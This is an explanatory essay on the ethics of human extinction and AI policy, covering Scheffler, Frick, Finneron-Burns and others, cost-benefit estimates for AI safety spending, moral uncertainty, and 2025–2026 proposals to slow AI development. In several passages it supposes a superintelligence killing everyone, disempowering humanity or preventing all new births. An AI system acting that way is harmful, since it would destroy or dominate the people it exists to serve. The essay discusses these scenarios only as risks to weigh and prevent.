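Scheffler's paper *Fear, Death, and Confidence* argues that it is reasonable to fear death, but that personal immortality would undermine our confidence in our values. It concludes that to sustain that confidence, "we should die and others should live." Scheffler worries that an endless life would lack the structure that makes things matter to us, whereas Williams worried that it would become tedious.

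In an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher sets out three reasons for this claim:

- We judge success by stages of life. Learning to read is an achievement for a child but not for an adult.
- Ideas such as loss, injury, health and safety get much of their meaning from the fact that we can die.
- Choices matter partly because time is scarce. Someone who could never die would always have another chance.

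As Danaher points out, the argument is about a life that can't end. Bostrom's 1,400 years is an average. At that death rate, half of people would die within about 970 years, and anyone could die tomorrow. Some of the argument may still apply, since choosing the wrong career matters less if you have time for thirty others. But it would still matter, and a long life could have stages too. The argument gives us reason to expect that very long-lived people would value somewhat different things, but it hardly justifies refusing the extra years.

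### Whether we want successors for our own sake

If your activities lose value without later generations, you might seem to have a selfish reason to want those generations to exist. Gustafsson and Kosonen observe that Prudential Longtermism might then be true even for people who die young. But they note that Scheffler denies that future generations give us prudential reasons, and they do not pursue this argument.

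Scheffler's later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), gives four kinds of reasons to care about them. The first is that the value of our activities depends on humanity's survival. The second is that many of us love humanity. The third is that extinction would destroy other things we value, such as singing, friendship and jokes. The fourth is that we and our successors depend on each other, which makes something like reciprocity possible.

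Greaves, who reviewed Scheffler's book, doubts that these reasons are an alternative to the broadly utilitarian case. If the first is a matter of self-interest, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give it much weight, because we would be worrying about whether our own lives felt less worthwhile when quadrillions of people might never live. Scheffler rejects the self-interested reading. He says we have an interest in future generations' survival partly because they already matter to us, so that interest can't be the only reason they matter.

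Greaves thinks that, after this reply, the first reason only repeats either that we love and value humanity or the utilitarian claim that future people matter. Saying that we love humanity also describes our feelings without explaining why we should have them. She adds that the existence of later people may not itself make our lives better. It may only be that, if they are going to exist, we live better by helping them. She also says it isn't obvious that needing to be needed is healthy.

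Her objections show that Scheffler needs to explain why humanity is worth loving. But the explanation needn't appeal to total well-being. Parents don't love a child for the amount of happiness the child adds to the world, and wouldn't accept two other children as a replacement.

### Humanity as something worth preserving

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value (value for its own sake), and that we respond properly to this value by sustaining humanity. Similarly, someone who loves a language wants people to go on speaking it, but needn't want as many speakers as possible.

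A person who values humanity for its own sake can think that adding happy people is neutral and still regard extinction as a great loss. This view also gives another reason for Parfit's judgement that a nuclear war that killed everyone would be much worse than one that killed 99% of people. Killing everyone would end humanity, which matters on this view however many descendants the survivors would have had. It is hard to say how much humanity's value should count against the lives of particular people, and whether humanity would still be worth preserving if nearly all later lives were miserable.

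The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the strongest reasons to prolong our species will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending it sooner. This could create a tragic conflict, because any generation that chose to be the last would have projects that needed successors.

### What we owe to the dead and to each other

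On some views, letting humanity die out would wrong nobody if everyone alive freely agreed to it, because everyone affected would have consented and people who never exist can't complain. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, reply that it would wrong our forebears. Many of them gave up life, limb or livelihood for the good of posterity, and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

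In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) objects that the argument from past sacrifices leaves unclear what realising the benefits of a sacrifice means. If people died for their grandchildren's freedom, for example, the grandchildren may already have realised the benefit by living freely. She also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that being brought into existence can benefit someone. In a reply in the collection edited by Campbell and Torpman, Kaczmarek and Beard maintain that we wrong past people by squandering what they gave up for us. This is most convincing where people meant to benefit a long line of successors, but many probably had their own children or country in mind.

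Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four things that might make extinction wrong:

1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. It would end rational life and civilisation.
3. It would cause existing people pain or death.
4. It would cause various psychological traumas.

"What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" by Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent future people from existing, end rational life and civilization, cause living people pain or early death, and cause them psychological harm. The paper judges these reasons by contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks rules that no individual could reasonably reject. On this view, only the last two reasons count, because only they give someone a complaint. Samuel Scheffler conjectures that people would find much less value in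 their own lives if they knew humanity would soon die out. If he is right, the psychological harm carries much more weight, since even a painless extinction might leave the last generations in despair.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) find that Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume that merely possible people can't be harmed by never existing, and they challenge this assumption. Without it, the first item on the list could count too.

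Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, applies this dispute to AI. On "equivalence" views, extinction is bad only because of how it happens. "Further-loss" views add that something else is lost, and "pro-extinctionist" views hold that it would be better if we were gone. Finneron-Burns's account is an equivalence view. On this account, launching a superintelligence that kills everyone is still wrong because eight billion people would have a complaint, though the hundred trillion who would never live add nothing to that complaint.

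### How long a delay survival would justify

None of these arguments implies that the population should be as large as possible. In the film *Annie Hall*, a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks this is funny because we don't need humanity to last forever, only for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after our deaths. On this view, the value of humanity's survival is limited, so it doesn't automatically outweigh the lives of existing people.

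Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and nothing else threatens humanity. Suppose also that 0.78% of existing people die each year before the launch, and that a successful launch gives the rest 1,400 years each. The table shows how the launch date depends on the value placed on humanity's survival, beyond the value of existing people's own lives.

| Value placed on humanity's survival | Launch when risk falls to | Wait |
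|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 11 years |
| As much as 1,400 years for everyone now alive | 3% | 18 years |
| Ten times as much | 0.5% | 36 years |
| Total view, with a hundred trillion future lives of 80 years | 0.005% | Nearly 80 years |

The longer waits are rough estimates, because the real death rate would rise as people aged. Still, someone who values survival this way can be much more cautious than Bostrom's planner and much less cautious than a supporter of the total view. The exact delay depends on how much weight they give to humanity's survival, and none of the arguments establishes what that weight should be.

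The total view and Scheffler's argument can also lead to different conclusions about whether to launch superintelligence at all. If natural disasters were the only other danger and had a 0.01% chance of causing extinction each century, humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving another 10,000 years without superintelligence, which may be all Scheffler's argument requires. Someone who accepts that argument and her own death could then decline to launch and lose little of what she cares about. On the total view, refusing forever might forfeit the settlement of space and most of the future's expected value. But if the risk of extinction from other causes were 0.1% a year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving another thousand years, and anyone who wanted it to survive would have a strong reason to launch a system that could remove the danger.

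### Whether AI successors would be enough

Scheffler asks whether a new species of nonhuman persons would console us if human beings disappeared. He thinks it might help, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but doubts it would seem as good as humanity's survival. People find comfort in imagining a future where they would still be at home, among those they love or in a community they belong to, and he doubts nonhuman persons could give us this. It wouldn't be enough for them to share our values either, because we want human beings to survive even though their values will change in ways we might not welcome.

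AI successors would probably preserve the point of some activities and not others. They could continue a mathematician's work, but would have no use for a cure for cancer.

Frick's argument depends on what counts as humanity, and Finneron-Burns notes that he leaves open what its survival would mean. She observes that people often speak of humanity almost as a corporate entity, separate from the individuals in it. On that view, a gradual change from human to artificial members might count as survival, much as a university outlasts its students. It would be much harder to call it survival if a superintelligence killed everyone and started again. Our debt to past generations raises a similar question, because whether AI successors could make those generations' sacrifices worthwhile depends on whom the people who made them were trying to help.

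On the total view, enough happy digital minds could make up for the loss of humanity, but on Finneron-Burns's contractualist account, their happiness would do nothing to answer the complaints of the people the AI had killed.

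## Choosing AI policy when the value of future lives is disputed

People who disagree about whether future lives matter can still agree on much of AI policy, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all.

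### Spending that present lives already justify

Like Jones, governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, for example when they decide whether to make a road safer. Economists use the term "value of a statistical life" for the amount people would together pay to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

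Shulman and Thornley apply this method to events that kill at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a total risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. An American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose a package of measures that includes AI safety research, early detection of new pathogens and arms control, and assess it as follows:

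1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. It lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
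5. If the benefit comes only at the end of the decade and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
6. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, the $11.8 million value and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

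The least certain step is the 0.1-point reduction. The argument for it is that, in a large set of worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This claim is modest, but it rests on judgement rather than measurement. If the true reduction were 0.05 points, the package would fail on the cautious assumptions but pass on the more realistic ones.

### The calculation for AI alone

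AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. Whether they are worth the cost depends on how dangerous AI is.

The research group AI Impacts regularly asks researchers how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts collected its latest results in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about one in ten invited researchers took part, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

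The question has no deadline, and it includes outcomes in which people survive without power. A cautious assumption is that half of the 10% is extinction and that the risk is spread evenly over a century, which makes the risk of extinction this decade about 0.5%. If $10 billion of safety work removed a hundredth of that risk, it would save 16,500 American lives in expectation. After the same discounting, those lives would be worth $59 billion, and about $47 billion of that benefit would go to Americans already alive.

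The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts this chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%.

Some people inside the industry give much higher numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton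 called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. These individuals chose to speak out, so their opinions don't show what researchers in general believe.

The table assumes that safety work costs $1 billion a year and removes a hundredth of the risk. It counts only American lives, at $7 million each.

| Estimate | Risk | Lives saved | Value today | Cost |
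|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts median, adjusted as above | 0.5% in ten years, everyone killed | 16,500 | $59 billion | $10 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | 1% by 2030, a tenth of people killed | 3,300 | $18 billion | $4 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | 0.08% by 2030, a tenth of people killed | 264 | $1.4 billion | $4 billion |
| Hubinger | 10% in ten years, everyone killed | 330,000 | $1.2 trillion | $10 billion |

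The money is well spent unless AI progress is slow, and even then it would be well spent if it removed 3% of the risk instead of 1%. So someone who doubts this probably disagrees with the others about how fast AI is improving or whether safety research works, not about the value of future people.

The table also leaves out the benefits of preventing smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of harm from AI. They thought 18 of these had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 if developers and governments carry on as usual.

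### What longtermism adds

If a safety measure is already worth its cost to people alive today, longtermism adds a reason to fund it but doesn't change the decision. Shulman and Thornley think this is true of most of the best ways to reduce existential risk. They also expect spending beyond these to achieve much less, partly because each safety measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but the second one adopted would remove only a quarter of a point.

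Shulman and Thornley conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss. This seems plausible for pandemics, where many cheap measures are available, but less clear for AI. If making superintelligence safe takes decades of delay, that delay may be the most important measure and one that present people would not choose for their own sake.

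Longtermism also supports measures that do little for anyone now alive, such as refuges where a few survivors could wait out a disaster and then rebuild civilisation. Refuges would be much less useful against a superintelligence that was trying to kill everyone. Shulman and Thornley would fund them with what citizens are willing to contribute for moral reasons. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year.

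People might be willing to give more after hearing the arguments. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade their fellow citizens in this way rather than push governments to spend more than citizens would support.

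### Where the recommendations part

Suppose a government could lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. This would save 330 American lives in expectation, worth $2.3 billion. The total view also counts future lives, and if a hundred trillion people are expected to follow, the reduction would add a hundred million lives in expectation. Even at $4,500 each, the price of saving a child from malaria in Thornley's example, those lives would justify spending another $450 billion. Shulman and Thornley think no democratic government could keep its voters' support while spending that much, and that this makes the longtermist argument a poor basis for public policy.

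Even the average view shares this problem with the total view. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* measures the importance of avoiding a catastrophe by the largest sacrifice we should impose on the present generation to avoid it. On the average view, this sacrifice grows in proportion to the number of future people. If the lives of everyone who has lived so far are worth 40 points on average, and future lives would average 80, each future person justifies a sacrifice of 40 points. A present generation of eight billion people with lives worth 80 points each has 640 billion points in total, so the prospect of only 16 billion future people would justify sacrificing all of them.

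The views also differ on long delays. Cost-benefit analysis counts missed medical progress against caution, and on Bostrom's models a launch becomes acceptable for people now alive long before it does on the total view. A delay of a few years that makes AI much safer may suit everyone, but a delay of several decades would deprive most people now alive of their chance of a longer life.

The disagreement is greatest over catastrophes that spare everyone now alive. If a superintelligence looked after all existing people but permanently prevented new births, nobody would die early, so the value of a statistical life would not justify spending anything to prevent this. On the total view, it would be almost as bad as killing everyone. A nuclear war, by contrast, could kill billions of people before humanity recovered. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the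 chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1%. Present people therefore have more reason to spend money on nuclear risk than a longtermist with the same budget.

### Deciding under moral uncertainty

Many people aren't sure which view is right. One proposal is to take each option, multiply the value that each moral theory gives it by our credence in that theory (how likely we think it is to be true), and add up the results. We then choose the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximising expected moral value.

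In an earlier example, fast AI development raised the risk of extinction from 5% to 10% and gave a 30-year-old about 140 more years of life expectancy. If everyone now alive gained as much, the total would be 1.1 trillion life-years. On the total view, the extra risk means an expected loss of five trillion lives of 80 years each, or 400 trillion life-years. If you are 99% sure that only existing people count and give the total view the remaining 1%, slow development is still the better choice, because 1% of 400 trillion is 4 trillion, which is more than the 1.1 trillion gained. The same is true at any credence in the total view above about 0.3%.

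Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017) that as the populations at stake grow, the total view and critical-level views outweigh their rivals, even for someone who thinks the rivals much more likely. Dividing your credence equally between the total view and a critical level of 20 is equivalent to accepting a critical level of 10. Extinction then counts as a loss whenever future lives would be worth more than 10 on average.

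The theories have no common unit, just as there was none for adding and averaging over copies of a person. The calculation above assumed that a life-year matters equally on both theories. We could instead rescale them so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same size on each. The view with 99% of your credence would then easily outweigh the other. But rescaling in every decision prevents a theory from counting for more when, according to that theory, far more is at stake.

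Another approach is a moral parliament, in which you imagine that each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it, and the delegates negotiate over what you should do. Delegates for the total view can't win just by citing the enormous number of possible future lives, because their share of the votes is limited to your credence in that view. But they can concede on matters they care less about in exchange for lower extinction risk.

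Such a bargain looks possible for AI. In Bostrom's model, waiting a few years past the best date can remove much of the risk while existing people lose little. Delegates for existing people might accept the longer wait if the others agreed to fund research on ageing. The idea doesn't specify how the delegates should bargain, and the outcome could depend on the rules. Under simple majority rule, 51% of the delegates could ignore the rest. If a randomly chosen delegate decided whenever the delegates failed to agree, even a small minority would have some bargaining power.

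### Whether existing people's interests should guide society

Bostrom regards his person-affecting analysis as only one component of morality, perhaps with its own caucus in a moral parliament. Several readers thought his paper gave it a larger role. One objected that Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for building superintelligence without saying that the analogy holds only under certain moral assumptions. The same reader argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity might not have survived.

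Bostrom replied that societies usually decide on a narrower basis than his, because voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and relatively little to foreigners alive today. He thinks "benefit currently existing citizens" describes their behaviour less badly than "benefit all possible future people". He even suggests that governments may harm future generations overall, by leaving them large debts from present consumption.

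His critic answered that governments do plan for nuclear waste and the climate well beyond the lifetimes of present voters. Caring less about future people is also very different from being indifferent to extinction. If everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, practically any politician would call it a catastrophe.

Both views have supporting evidence, but they partly address different questions. Bostrom is probably right that governments mostly serve the living, but that doesn't show that they should, or that living people care only about the length and quality of their own lives. A government that wanted to serve existing citizens would have to count their wish for humanity to continue. Shulman and Thornley's method does this by including what people would pay for moral reasons.

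Another reader defended Bostrom's approach. He called any theory "ghastly" if it treats eight billion living people as negligible next to 10<sup>23</sup> possible ones. But he admitted that his own case for faster AI depends largely on the risk being low.

Häggström worries about how policymakers will use the paper, whatever Bostrom intended. In a 2016 book, he expressed the same worry about a calculation that supported the opposite conclusion, Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than a hundred million lives. Taken literally, either calculation could justify enormous sacrifices based on a single theory.

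### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

The main positions on how fast to develop AI all depend on claims about how risky AI is and what a delay would achieve, but only opponents of delay also need to claim that future lives matter little.

| Position | What it asks for | Premise it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A ban on superintelligence | Building it with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone |
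| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | The means to slow AI down if necessary | Risks may outpace oversight, and the means take time to build |
| Amodei | Slower development and outside evaluators | Extra time would make AI much safer |
| Opponents of delay | No forced slowdown | AI would soon save many lives at a low risk, and future lives count for little |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" of old age. But his launch-or-never model supports a ban if the risk that AI kills everyone is above 97%. At 99%, launching would give people an expected 14 years of life instead of 40. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't need to appeal to future generations. Someone who puts the risk at 50% would need another reason for a ban, such as concern for later generations or confidence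 that waiting will make a launch much safer.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 makes a weaker claim. It warns that society "may need the option to buy time" but lacks the tools to slow the whole industry deliberately. People who disagree about the right launch date can all support this, because none of them can choose a date without those tools. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reported over 1,100 signatories from leading AI companies, and Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* later put the number above 1,250.

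In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development and independent evaluation of AI models, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Earlier that year he had insisted that pushing ahead was the only option, as Häggström complained at the time. If superintelligence would have prevented every death during a two-year delay, the delay would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 1.6 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. A reduction that large is plausible if the risk is 10% or more and researchers use the time well, but impossible if the risk is already below 1.6%.

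Opponents of delay often say that a government which forces AI companies to slow down is responsible for the deaths that faster medical progress would have prevented. One of Bostrom's readers compared such a government to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation. Another answered that the disease kills the patient, and that slowing the search for a cure is not the same as harming someone. This distinction matters for blame, but a government choosing between policies should count the deaths in either case, weighted by the chance that AI would have prevented them.

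Some people object to a ban for non-medical reasons. At a panel in November 2026, after the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced systems, the entrepreneur Max Hodak said that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). If he is right, people now alive would live under that surveillance, and if the ban were permanent, future generations would too. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

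The AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey were divided on what speed of development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. The public seems more cautious. In a September 2026 poll for Politico, described in Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), 45% to 51% of people in each of six countries favoured a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% to 40% wanted to continue for the benefits.

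American polls suggest that support for an AI ban depends on what it covers. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports support for a proposal to ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new regulator sets safety rules. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. Both results make sense if many people want better AI but not superintelligence.
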